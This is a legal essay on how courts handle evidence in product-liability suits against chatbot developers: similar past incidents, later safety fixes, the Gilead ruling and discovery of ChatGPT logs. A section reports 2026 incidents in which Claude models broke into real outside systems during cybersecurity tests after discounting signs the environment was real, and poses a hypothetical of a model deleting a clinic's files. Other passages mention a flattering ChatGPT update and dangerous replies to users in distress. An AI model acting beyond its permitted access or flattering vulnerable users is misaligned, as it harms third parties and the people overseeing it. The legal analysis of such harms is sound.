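| Whether Autopilot was on | Whether the feature in dispute was on |
| Type of collision | Type of request and length of the conversation |
| Alleged defect | Alleged flaw |
| Proof that is not hearsay | An authentic log, an admission or a witness |
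| Any other relevant facts | The user's age and health, and what the user did next |

The plaintiffs gave specific details about only three crashes:

- In 2016, Josh Brown crashed a 2015 Model S after relying on Autopilot for a long time without paying attention.
- In Kanagawa, Japan, a Model X was following a slower vehicle. When that vehicle moved aside to avoid an obstruction, the Tesla sped up and failed to detect a stopped vehicle, a motorcycle and pedestrians.
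- A few months before the Florida crash, a driver named Banner turned on Autopilot in a Model 3 and took his hands off the wheel. About ten seconds later the car hit a truck that was crossing the highway.

Tesla argued that none of these crashes resembled the one in the case. George McGee, the driver in Florida, was pressing the accelerator, which Tesla said disabled automatic braking. He had his hands on the wheel, had looked away only briefly to find his phone, and hit a vehicle parked sideways beside the road.

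Bloom admitted evidence of all three crashes in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), issued on July 13, the day before the trial. The crashes had all happened within three years of McGee's. One driver had been watching a movie, one had been asleep, and the third was distracted for an unknown reason. She reasoned that the crashes tended to show Tesla had been warned that its monitoring did not keep drivers attentive. McGee's hands on the wheel made little difference, because he was distracted too. Tesla had not shown that a vehicle's angle affected whether the car would detect it. The parties still disputed what pressing the accelerator had switched off, and pressing it affected only one of the alleged defects anyway.

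Much of this reasoning depends on how broadly Bloom described the problem. The four crashes were alike if the defect was that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention, but not if it was that the car failed to brake for a vehicle parked beside the road while the driver was accelerating. The broader description was fair here because the plaintiffs alleged inadequate monitoring as one of the defects.

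Bloom excluded the other 229 accidents, of which 211 were frontal crashes from a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, and 18 were accidents Tesla had acknowledged in written answers. The plaintiffs had not said which models the cars were, what they had hit or even whether the accidents had happened before McGee's. Bloom said these details might not matter, but she could not tell without them.

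### The crash investigators' conclusions

The plaintiffs also wanted to use the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that had investigated the Brown crash. A federal statute bars any part of the Board's own reports from suits for damages "resulting from a matter mentioned in the report". Bloom allowed individual investigators' factual reports but excluded the Board's reports, including its conclusions about probable cause. She later excluded the Board's safety recommendations too, although one of the plaintiffs' experts, Missy Cummings, had cited one in her opinions.

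The plaintiffs argued that the statute covers only suits over the accident in the report, so it shouldn't apply to a report about a different crash. Bloom replied that a "matter" could also be the alleged design defect. The plaintiffs then asked to use at least the factual parts of the Board's report, but she refused that too.

Congress wanted the Board to write freely about how to prevent accidents. If courts could decide lawsuits based on its reports, companies and victims would have a strong motive to influence what the Board wrote. The drawback in *Benavides* was that jurors could not hear the conclusions of neutral experts who had studied Autopilot years before the crash. The statute does not cover NHTSA's reports.

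### The second order

Six days into the trial, Bloom partly changed her mind. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025), she admitted evidence of the crashes among NHTSA's 211 that happened before McGee's, but only to show that Tesla had notice. She accepted that proving notice requires less similarity between crashes. The plaintiffs said that in each of these crashes, an inattentive driver using Autopilot had hit something directly ahead. NHTSA had found the problem in every model and software version, and Tesla had told the agency in 2023 that it affected all cars with Autopilot.

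The plaintiffs could also show jurors Tesla's written answers about the 18 accidents, but could not go into detail about them.

Bloom added in a footnote that warnings could be relevant even if Tesla received them after it sold McGee the car, because Tesla could update the software of cars already on the road. Her point applies even more strongly to chatbots, because a developer can change one at any time. A complaint received the day before a harmful conversation may therefore be relevant to what the developer should have done.

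After losing, Tesla argued that the Eleventh Circuit had never approved a relaxed test for notice. In *Henderson v. Ford* (2023), the court had applied the usual test to evidence of what a manufacturer knew. Tesla also said that some of the rulings Bloom relied on concerned only what a party must disclose before trial, and that others came from courts whose decisions do not bind her. Tesla's reading is plausible, but the Eleventh Circuit has also said that the test allows "some play in the joints" depending on how a party wants to use the evidence.

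The jury instruction reduced the danger of unfair prejudice. By Tesla's account, Bloom told jurors not to infer that a defect had caused the earlier accidents or that the circumstances were similar, and to consider the accidents only as evidence that Tesla knew of them. But the plaintiffs then cited dozens of such accidents to support punitive damages, and Tesla said this had probably influenced the $200 million punitive award. It may have, because jurors who understand that they should treat a long list of crashes only as warnings may still find that hard to do once a lawyer asks them to punish the company for ignoring those warnings.

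If the Eleventh Circuit decides this question in Tesla's appeal, its ruling will bind federal judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states want the court to throw out the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The ruling would not affect the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, where courts can already use the relaxed test under *Laird*.

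### From crashes to conversations

If a family offers another user's conversation as evidence of a defect, the judge will first want to know whether both people used the same version of the product, since different versions can share a name. A different version is not necessarily a problem, because a flaw can remain from one model to the next.

Experts can test this kind of similarity more easily for chatbots than for cars. Suppose an expert sends the same 200 messages about medicine to an old version and its successor. If the old version gives harmful replies 19% of the time and the successor 17%, the two versions are similar in the way that matters, even if the developer retrained the model in between. If the successor's rate is 2%, a complaint about the old version is weak evidence about the new one's design.

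The judge should also compare what the users asked. A conversation in which the chatbot told another patient to stop taking lithium is close to the case of the man with bipolar disorder, while one about how to load a gun is not. But the family might describe the defect as a tendency to agree with whatever the user wants to do, which could cover both conversations. The developer would call that description too vague, much as Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' summary of the NHTSA crashes didn't explain how any of them had happened. The family should therefore have to show that the same feature, such as a training signal that rewarded flattery, led the chatbot to agree in each conversation.

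Differences in safeguards can matter more than differences in the model. If the other user had reached the model through a different company's app that lacked ChatGPT's filters, his conversation would be weak evidence about ChatGPT. The length of the conversations also matters if the family claims that the filters weaken as a conversation goes on.

Each family in the coordinated cases will probably want its jury to hear about the others. Another family's complaint is hearsay if it is offered to prove that ChatGPT harmed that family's son, but it can show that OpenAI had been warned from the day it learned of the complaint. The Raines sued in August 2025, so their complaint cannot prove what OpenAI knew that April. If another user died in July 2025 after using the same version as Adam Raine, that user's chat log might still help to show a defect, because a design can be dangerous before its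 maker knows it.

### Is the similarity rule too strict?

Kidd and colleagues support the original test but object that a growing minority of courts have turned it into an almost total ban. In one of their examples, *Chism v. CNH* (2011), a man lost an arm after climbing onto a piece of farm equipment, and the manufacturer said it had no reason to expect anyone to climb on it. The court excluded evidence that other people had been hurt climbing on the company's machines, because those accidents involved other models and the victims had not stood in the same place. Those differences hardly matter to whether the company should have expected people to climb on its machines.

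They also warn that strict courts exclude statistics that safety engineers rely on every day. If a manufacturer can't use its accident data to defend a design, it has less reason to collect the data. Jonathan Hoffman went further in a 2008 article, arguing that courts should abolish the test and apply the ordinary rules of evidence. Kidd and colleagues reply that the test is still useful if judges remember it is only a way of judging relevance.

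The best argument for the test is that each incident can turn into a small trial of its own, with witnesses who disagree about what happened. If the lawyers in *Benavides* had spent two hours on each of the 211 crashes, testimony would have taken about 70 days at six hours a day. Bloom's second order avoided this by limiting what the crashes could be used to prove.

A strict similarity test is most unfair when the defendant has the details of the other incidents. In *Caterpillar v. Keskes* (1994), which Rumberger recommends to manufacturers, a Florida appeals court canceled an order to hand over accident reports on 73 forklift models because the plaintiff had not first shown that the accidents were similar. A family suing a chatbot developer could face the same problem, because it needs other users' logs to show that their conversations were similar.

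### What the 2026 cybersecurity incidents could prove

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they did.

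Suppose a hospital later uses a Claude model to move patient records, and the model enters a neighboring clinic's system and deletes files. The clinic sues Anthropic.

The incidents would be strong evidence of notice. The clinic could use the assessment as Anthropic's own statement, and it shows the company knew its models could ignore signs that they should not enter a real system and enter it anyway. The clinic would not have to show that the hospital's task closely resembled a cybersecurity test. But if the files had disappeared in June 2026, an assessment published in September would not by itself prove what Anthropic knew in June.

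The incidents are weaker evidence of a defect. The models in the tests were working on cybersecurity tasks and had been told they were in a simulation, while the hospital's model was moving records in a real network. The model versions and safeguards might also differ. The clinic would have a better argument if the log showed that the model had detected it was in the wrong system and continued, because Anthropic itself described the flaw as disregarding such evidence.

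Even then, a new test might be more useful. An expert could build a harmless copy of the hospital's network and count how often the same version enters the clinic's part of it. If it did so in 30 of 200 runs, the four earlier incidents would add little proof of a defect, and a judge could exclude them for that purpose under Rule 403.

If the log were missing, Anthropic might blame a human hacker. The incidents would show that Claude models could break into a system, but a hacker could have done it too. The clinic would need other evidence, such as a record that the model was connected to its network when the files disappeared.

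The clinic could not use the misconfiguration to argue that Anthropic is a careless company and must have been careless again. If a similar misconfiguration had let the model into the clinic's system, however, the earlier one would show that Anthropic knew such a mistake was possible and what it could lead to. Anthropic might respond that it investigated the incidents and published the results. That would not prove that it took care with the hospital's model, but it could help to rebut a claim for punitive damages that the company had deliberately ignored the danger. (Any changes it made to its models afterward fall under a separate rule on later fixes.)

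A developer that expects plaintiffs to quote its incident reports has a reason to publish less, and the statute that protects the NTSB's reports does not cover its own. But staying silent is also risky, because employees will still have written to one another about the incident, and jurors who read those messages would learn that the company knew of the danger and told nobody.

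## Whether later fixes prove the earlier design was unsafe

Manufacturers often change a product after someone is hurt. Jurors who hear about the change may take it as an admission that the old version was dangerous. Federal courts usually exclude this evidence, while California courts often admit it. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT many times since Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, so this difference could affect what juries learn in the ChatGPT cases.

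### What Rule 407 excludes

Federal *Rule 407* covers subsequent remedial measures, which are changes made after an injury that would have made the injury less likely. If a tenant falls on a dark staircase and the landlord then installs a light, the tenant cannot use the light to prove that the landlord was negligent. A plaintiff also cannot use a later change to prove that a product was defective or needed a warning. The drafters meant the rule to cover repairs, new company policies, and firing employees.

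The drafters of the rule against using later repairs to prove fault gave two reasons for it. First, a repair is not necessarily an admission of fault, because people also make repairs after accidents that were nobody's fault. In an 1869 railway case, an English judge denied that the world must have been foolish in the past just because it "gets wiser as it gets older". The drafters conceded that this reason would not justify the rule by itself, since a repair may still be some evidence of fault. The second reason, which they found more persuasive, is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

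A judge may admit evidence of a later fix for other purposes. In *Powers v. J. B. Michael* (1964), a road contractor had put up warning signs after an accident, and the signs helped show that it controlled that part of the road. A fix can also prove that a precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes this. A developer can therefore keep the evidence out by conceding that it could have added a safeguard and arguing only that the safeguard's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), the Ninth Circuit accepted that approach from a snow thrower manufacturer.

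Another exception is impeachment, which means challenging a witness's credibility. Courts apply it narrowly because almost every defense witness says the product was safe, so a broad exception would let plaintiffs introduce nearly any later fix to cast doubt on that. In *Kelly v. Crown Equipment* (1992), an expert praised a forklift's design although he had later helped to change it, and a federal appeals court still kept the change from the jury. A plaintiff would have a better argument for introducing a later fix if an OpenAI engineer testified that nobody could have made GPT-4o any safer.

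### Why California often admits later fixes

Section 1151 of the California Evidence Code excludes evidence of later fixes only as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the section does not apply to strict liability claims, which require neither.

Darrell Ault suffered serious injuries when a vehicle called a Scout fell 500 feet into a canyon. He blamed the vehicle's gear box, which the manufacturer had made from an aluminum alloy. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer switched to malleable iron. The trial judge let jurors hear about the switch, and they awarded Ault $700,000.

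Justice Stanley Mosk, writing for the majority, found it "manifestly unrealistic" to think that a mass producer would risk countless new lawsuits by leaving a product unimproved to keep one piece of evidence out of court. Justice William Clark, dissenting, pointed out that carmakers change hundreds of things in each year's model, often to cut costs or increase sales, and called it absurd to treat every change as an admission.

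In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the California Supreme Court extended *Ault* to warnings added later. But most states disagree with California, and a 1997 amendment to Rule 407 made clear that the federal rule covers claims over defective products.

The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco plead both strict liability and negligence. The judge could tell jurors to consider a later safeguard when they decide whether ChatGPT's design was defective, but not when they decide whether OpenAI was careless or acted with malice. Jurors may struggle to follow that instruction. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the families will probably lose their strict liability claims, and with them the benefit of *Ault*.

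### Applying the rule to GPT-4o

The Raines' case is in state court. If it were in federal court, Rule 407 would apply to the main events roughly as follows.

| Date | Event | Does Rule 407 exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | No, because this is the design in dispute |
| August 8, 2024 | GPT-4o's system card warns that users may form social relationships with the model | No, because the warning came before the injury |
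| April 11, 2025 | Adam Raine dies | This is the injury |
| April 28, 2025 | OpenAI starts withdrawing a flattering update released on April 25 | Probably not, because Adam never used that update |
| August 4, 2025 | ChatGPT starts reminding users to take breaks in long sessions | Yes, if reminders would have made his death less likely |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default model | Yes, on the same condition |
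| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Yes |
| October 3, 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress | Yes |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Probably, although OpenAI gave other reasons |

Whether Rule 407 applies to a change depends on when the person was hurt. If the flattering update harmed someone on April 27, its withdrawal the next day was a subsequent remedial measure. For someone harmed in June, the withdrawal came before the injury, so Rule 407 does not exclude it, and it could help prove that OpenAI knew flattery was dangerous. If a user's delusions grow for months while the developer changes the model several times, the judge would have to decide when the injury happened to determine which changes came after it.

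Rule 407 does not specify whether it applies when the defendant made the change without knowing about the injury. OpenAI added the break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued. If it had not yet heard of Adam's death, a plaintiff could argue that fear of his family's lawsuit could not have discouraged it from adding them. *Who Knew?*, a law review article by Boyko and Vacca, is about this situation. The Arizona Supreme Court decided in *Johnson v. State* (2010) that knowledge is unnecessary, because a defendant may also worry about claims it has not heard of.

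Plans made before an injury are not subsequent measures, even if the company carries them out later. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI said it had begun earlier that year to build more ways for families to use ChatGPT together. If an employee proposed parental controls in a March 2025 memo, the Raines could use the memo to show that OpenAI had thought of the controls before Adam died.

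The retirement of GPT-4o is a harder case. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had adopted what people liked about it. It did not mention safety. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, other companies could keep using GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Rule 407 covers changes that would have made the injury less likely, whatever the company's reason for making them, so it probably covers the retirement. But a plaintiff would lose little if the retirement were excluded, because retiring an unpopular model is weak evidence that the model was dangerous.

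OpenAI's earlier decision to bring GPT-4o back could be more damaging. It removed the model when it launched GPT-5, then restored it because some paying users preferred its warmth and conversational style. Restoring an old model is not a remedial measure. If GPT-4o harmed someone that autumn, the family could argue that OpenAI had a safer model and knowingly offered the older one as well. OpenAI could answer that users' preference for GPT-4o is a benefit that jurors must weigh against the model's risks.

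### The fix and the study behind it

Before fixing a product, a company usually investigates what went wrong. Many federal courts exclude evidence of the fix but admit evidence of the investigation. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court let jurors hear about a stress test that the manufacturer had run after a crash, because the test revealed a weakness but did not remedy it. The Ninth Circuit excluded a police department's internal investigation in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), but in a 1989 case over an airplane crash in Bali it held that a later report on the airline's operations was not a remedial measure.

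OpenAI's public statements often mix findings with fixes. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might at first direct someone to a suicide hotline, for example, but give a dangerous answer many messages later. This finding describes how the product already behaved, and because it is OpenAI's own statement, a plaintiff can use it despite the hearsay rule. The same post promised stronger safeguards for long conversations, and a federal judge could exclude that promise while admitting the finding.

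The results that OpenAI published on October 27, 2025 would be harder to separate into evidence about the old design and evidence about the fix. Clinicians had compared answers from GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers. The plaintiff would want to use GPT-4o's results to measure the old design. The developer would object that a comparison with the new model would reveal the fix to jurors. A judge could let an expert report only how often GPT-4o gave undesired answers, if OpenAI has handed over that figure.

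### Proving that a safer design was possible

A plaintiff who cannot use later fixes as evidence can still prove that the developer could have designed the product differently. How much proof they need depends on which of California's two tests for a design defect applies.

Under the consumer-expectation test, the plaintiff does not need to propose another design. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. A family could argue that anyone knows a chatbot should not help a teenager plan his death. OpenAI could reply that ordinary users do not know how reliably software can recognize a crisis over thousands of messages. The family's argument is stronger when a reply is blatantly dangerous than when each reply seems harmless and only the whole conversation reveals the danger.

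Under the risk-benefit test, jurors weigh the danger of the design against the feasibility and cost of a safer one, and any disadvantages the safer one would have had for the product and its users. In strict liability, the defendant bears the burden of proof on this question. In practice, the plaintiff still needs an alternative design, because it is hard to show that a flaw caused a death without showing what a chatbot without the flaw would have done.

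The alternative design must have been feasible at the time. The October 2025 update is a poor candidate in *Raine* because OpenAI built it on GPT-5, which it had not released when Adam died, and developed it with more than 170 clinicians. A smaller change to GPT-4o would be a better candidate. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its software for blocking dangerous replies sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. An expert could propose a lower threshold, show that OpenAI could have set it in April, and rerun the conversation with only that change.

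Lawyers may also disagree about what "at the time" means. A car leaves the factory once, so courts ask what its manufacturer could have done by then. Because a developer can keep changing a chatbot after release, plaintiffs will probably argue that OpenAI should have used whatever safeguards existed in April 2025, even if nobody had invented them when it released GPT-4o eleven months earlier. That argument is persuasive for a filter that takes a day to adjust, but less so for a safeguard that takes months of training and testing.

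### When a safer chatbot is less useful

A stricter safeguard will also interrupt people who are in no danger. Suppose 1,500 of a chatbot's one million weekly users show signs of planning suicide, the 0.15% rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. A proposed filter catches 90% of them, or 1,350 people. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. About 88% of the people it interrupts are therefore not planning suicide. They might include a nurse asking about overdoses, a novelist or someone grieving for a friend.

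Whether this makes the filter a bad design depends on what it does next. A notice with a helpline number takes the nurse a few seconds to read, and jurors could easily decide that seven unnecessary notices are worth one that reaches a person in danger. If the filter ends the conversation, the nurse doesn't get her answer, and a suicidal user may lose the only place where he was willing to talk. If it alerts the police, thousands of people lose their privacy. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not reporting self-harm to the police, although it may report imminent threats to other people.

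The plaintiff should therefore have an expert measure how the proposed design affects ordinary conversations as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI did this in 2026, when it tested short summaries that give ChatGPT safety-related context about a user. OpenAI reported that the summaries improved its model's performance by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without them. These results suggest that some safeguards do little to worsen ordinary conversations, but they do not show that OpenAI could have built the same safeguard in 2024.

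Experts may also disagree about which reply is better. Clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI's October 2025 study agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A plaintiff's expert would be safer choosing a design that prevents plainly dangerous replies, such as instructions for suicide, than one that only changes the chatbot's tone.

### The Gilead decision

In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), the California Supreme Court considered on August 3 whether a company can be liable for selling an acceptable product while it delays a safer one. Patients said that TDF, an HIV drug made by Gilead Sciences, had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. Gilead had also invented a related HIV drug, TAF, which the patients believed was safer. Gilead tested TAF on 20 people for two weeks, stopped developing it in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015. The patients alleged that Gilead had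 held TAF back to protect its profits from TDF until TDF's patent was about to expire. Gilead said the early study had not shown TAF to be better.

The patients conceded that TDF was not defective but argued that Gilead had been negligent in delaying TAF. The court rejected this claim, with one of seven justices dissenting. It held that a drug manufacturer owes users of a nondefective drug no duty of care in deciding whether and when to sell an allegedly safer alternative.

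Justice Joshua Groban's majority opinion relied heavily on how drugs reach patients. A company cannot know from a small early study that a drug is safer, because many promising drugs fail in larger trials. Even if TAF had succeeded, regulators might have rejected it or doctors might have preferred TDF. Groban also worried that companies that could be sued over unfinished drugs would avoid testing alternatives, or would spend money on small improvements instead of treatments for untreated diseases.

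Justice Kelli Evans objected in dissent that the decision gave drug companies "sweeping immunity". Law firms read the ruling more narrowly. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* noted that the reasoning depends heavily on TAF being untested and unapproved. Lawyers at King & Spalding wrote in Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities* that the ruling does not give companies blanket immunity for early drug development decisions.

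### What Gilead means for a developer with a safer model

*Gilead* does not prevent the families suing OpenAI from arguing that GPT-4o was defective. The majority did not change the law on ordinary defect claims, including claims that a company should have chosen a better design, so the families can use an unreleased model as evidence that a safer design was feasible. They also do not face California's bar on strict liability claims over the design of prescription drugs, which applied to the HIV patients.

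The decision matters if a jury finds that the old model was reasonably safe. Suppose a developer finishes a better model in February but waits until June to release it, and the old model harms someone in April. The majority did not decide whether companies outside the drug industry have a duty to release safer products. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero, who agreed only with the result, would have ruled that no manufacturer of a reasonably safe product owes its customers a safer alternative.

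The majority's reasoning protects the developer best if the new model is only a prototype that has done well on a few dozen test conversations. Like TAF in 2004, it might do worse in larger tests. It might also handle suicidal users better but give more help to hackers.

Much of that reasoning does not apply if the developer has finished testing the new model and is waiting for a marketing event to release it. No doctor has to choose the model for each user, and usually no regulator has to approve it. The developer can also compare the old and new models on the same conversations, so it may know which is safer for people in distress. Groban distinguished the duty the patients wanted from a duty to sell a safer drug that a company had already developed and approved. His concern about discouraging research would remain, but a court could limit the duty to models that were ready for release.

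### Does the repair rule suit software?

Mosk's argument in *Ault* seems even stronger for chatbots than for cars. A developer competes for users every week, and if it leaves a known danger in place, millions of people could bring new claims. OpenAI announced plans for new safeguards within a week of the Raines' suit, even though the suit was in California, where *Ault* might let jurors hear about those safeguards. This is only modest evidence that the risk did not deter OpenAI, because its lawyers may have expected to win the argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

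*Gilead* complicates the argument. In *Ault* (1974), the court doubted that mass producers would change their behavior to avoid creating evidence that could be used against them. In *Gilead* (2026), it accepted that drug companies might stop testing alternatives if the results could support a lawsuit. The positions are compatible because *Gilead* concerned a new kind of liability, while *Ault* concerned only a piece of evidence. Still, a company can abandon an optional study more easily than it can leave a publicized danger unfixed.

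Clark's objection also applies more strongly to software. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, 2026, four months after releasing it. If a developer is almost certain to update its chatbot within a few months of an injury, whether or not the old version was defective, the update has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of a defect. A targeted safeguard can be stronger evidence. Suppose that developers add one within two months of a death 60% of the time when the old design was defective and 30% of the time when it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which would raise a juror's estimate of the probability of a defect from 50% to 67%.

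California's approach suits software better than Rule 407 does, provided that judges use section 352 to exclude evidence of routine updates. Rule 407 excludes evidence of a targeted safeguard, even though the developer would probably have added it anyway. Many federal courts do not apply the rule to the study that revealed the problem, although the developer could more easily have decided not to run that study.

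## What happens when the developer holds the evidence

The developer holds most of the evidence a plaintiff needs, which may include its own study of its chatbot's flaws, and the plaintiff often doesn't know what exists. American judges can order the developer to hand over its records. If a record is gone, or nobody can explain what went wrong, a court may sometimes infer or presume a fact that the plaintiff can't prove directly. A new European Union directive goes further for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

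### What the plaintiff needs

The family of the man with bipolar disorder, who stopped taking his medicine after talking to a chatbot, would want at least these records:

| What the developer holds | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| His conversations and stored memories | What he told the chatbot and how it replied |
| The model version he used, with its filters and settings | How often a rerun produces the same kind of reply |
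| The hidden instructions in use on those dates | Whether an employee's decision encouraged the reply |
| Safety test results | What the company knew, and whether a safer design was feasible |
| Messages and minutes about risks and launch dates | Whether the company was careless or ignored a known danger |
| Other users' complaints and incident reports | Notice or, if the incidents were similar enough, a defect |

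His relatives may be able to download the conversations if they can open his account, but the download would normally leave out the hidden instructions and the results of internal safety checks.

### How disclosure works in the United States

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, a party can demand information that is relevant to a claim or defense, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. The information doesn't have to be admissible. Another user's complaint may be hearsay, for example, but it can lead the family to a witness. California's rule is similar.

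A federal judge decides whether a request is proportional by considering what is at stake, how much the records would help, what they would cost to produce and which side has access to them. The last factor favors a family suing a developer. But a demand for every conversation about medicine since 2022 would probably still fail. The family would do better to ask for conversations in which the same version of the system discussed stopping psychiatric drugs during the three months before the death.

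The family may not know which employee set a filter's threshold. Under Rule 30(b)(6), the family can name a subject, and the company must choose a witness and prepare that person to answer on its behalf. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang enforced this duty in March 2026 in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI. *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that she found OpenAI's witness, Vinnie Monaco, was not properly prepared and that a pattern of objections had frustrated the questioning. OpenAI had to make him available again.

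Developers will call many of these records trade secrets. Judges usually respond with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. In the New York litigation, the plaintiffs' experts had to search OpenAI's training data in one room in San Francisco, on laptops the company supplied, according to a court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes The New York Times and the Daily News.

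California gives trade secrets more protection. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a tire wanted the formula for its rubber. An appeals court held that they first had to explain why they needed the formula to prove their case, and their expert had not done so. A developer could argue that the family must give the same explanation before getting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The family may not need a copy of the weights if its expert can run the old version on the developer's computers.

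### What lawyers can keep secret

Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), a company can withhold what an engineer told its lawyer about a filter, but the family can still ask the engineer under oath what the filter did.

A separate rule protects "work product", meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. The other side can get the factual parts if it has a substantial need for them and can't obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. Suppose a developer's lawyers order a rerun of the man's conversation, and the developer later deletes the model. The family would have a strong claim to the results because nobody could repeat the test.

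A company can't protect an ordinary safety test from disclosure just by sending it through a law firm. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One, the bank's law firm hired a security company to investigate. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report because it would have needed a similar one even without a lawsuit. A developer that tests every model before release would face the same problem.

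A developer can also lose its lawyer-client privilege. In the New York litigation, Wang found that OpenAI had waived privilege for communications about its deletion of two datasets of books. OpenAI's objection was pending in January 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein upholds disovery of 20M ChatGPT chat logs of users* (2026). A developer that wants to tell jurors it deleted something in good faith can expect a similar dispute over what its lawyers advised.

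Companies have also asked courts to protect frank reviews of their own safety, arguing that employees will stop writing them if plaintiffs can read them. Courts have mostly refused. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit declined to protect routine safety reviews done before an accident, because companies have good reasons to carry them out anyway. California judges can't create new privileges, so an appeals court rejected this one in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). The legislature has protected some hospital reviews by statute and could do the same for AI incident reports. Without such a law, a family can normally get a developer's internal report on how its testers broke a model's safeguards.

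### What the developer must keep

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone sues. A letter from a dead user's family would normally trigger this duty.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies if the company should have kept electronic data, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may do what is necessary to repair that harm, such as letting the family tell jurors about the loss. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling jurors to presume that the data was unfavorable or deciding the case against the company. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court for New York confirmed that carelessness is not enough to justify these two measures.

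Preserving a retired model means keeping its weights and everything else needed to rerun it, including the hidden instructions in use on each date and the software that ran the model. Storing the weights is cheap because a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping old software working costs more. A developer could not replace lost weights by retraining, because training involves randomness and would produce a different model.

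When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available to other companies, so it still had a version, but not necessarily the exact version a user talked to in April 2025. The families should ask early for a list of saved versions and a court order to preserve them. An order also gives them a stronger remedy, because Rule 37(b) lets a judge punish a company for violating one without finding that it meant to hide anything.

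### The dispute over ChatGPT logs in New York

The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, and other publishers and authors followed. They wanted users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. In January 2025, after the newspapers complained that OpenAI was deleting logs, Judge Wang denied their request for "wholesale preservation". Her May 13 order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order* (Wang, 2025), recounts that she had asked at the January hearing whether OpenAI could set some of the data apart. The order required OpenAI to keep and set apart the logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI asked her to reconsider two days later.

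The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended in September 2025, but the company kept the logs it had already set aside. If a person harmed that summer deleted his chats, a copy may therefore still exist because of an unrelated copyright case.

The parties next argued about the size of the sample. OpenAI compresses older conversations, so only a few details, such as the date, can be searched. According to a brief by OpenAI (2025), the newspapers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and finally agreed to 20 million. OpenAI then said it should hand over only the conversations that a search linked to the newspapers' work. By the newspapers' own estimate, these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of all conversations, or roughly 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million.

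OpenAI's best argument was about privacy. Its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status can still be sensitive after those are gone. The users had no chance to object. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had let the Times withhold its own employees' chat logs.

Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million chat logs in November 2025 and stood by the order in December. She reasoned that even conversations without copied articles could bear on OpenAI's fair use defense. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but that Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had provided their data voluntarily and nobody disputed OpenAI's right to keep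 it. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as calling Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard is deferential, so another judge could reasonably weigh the interests differently.

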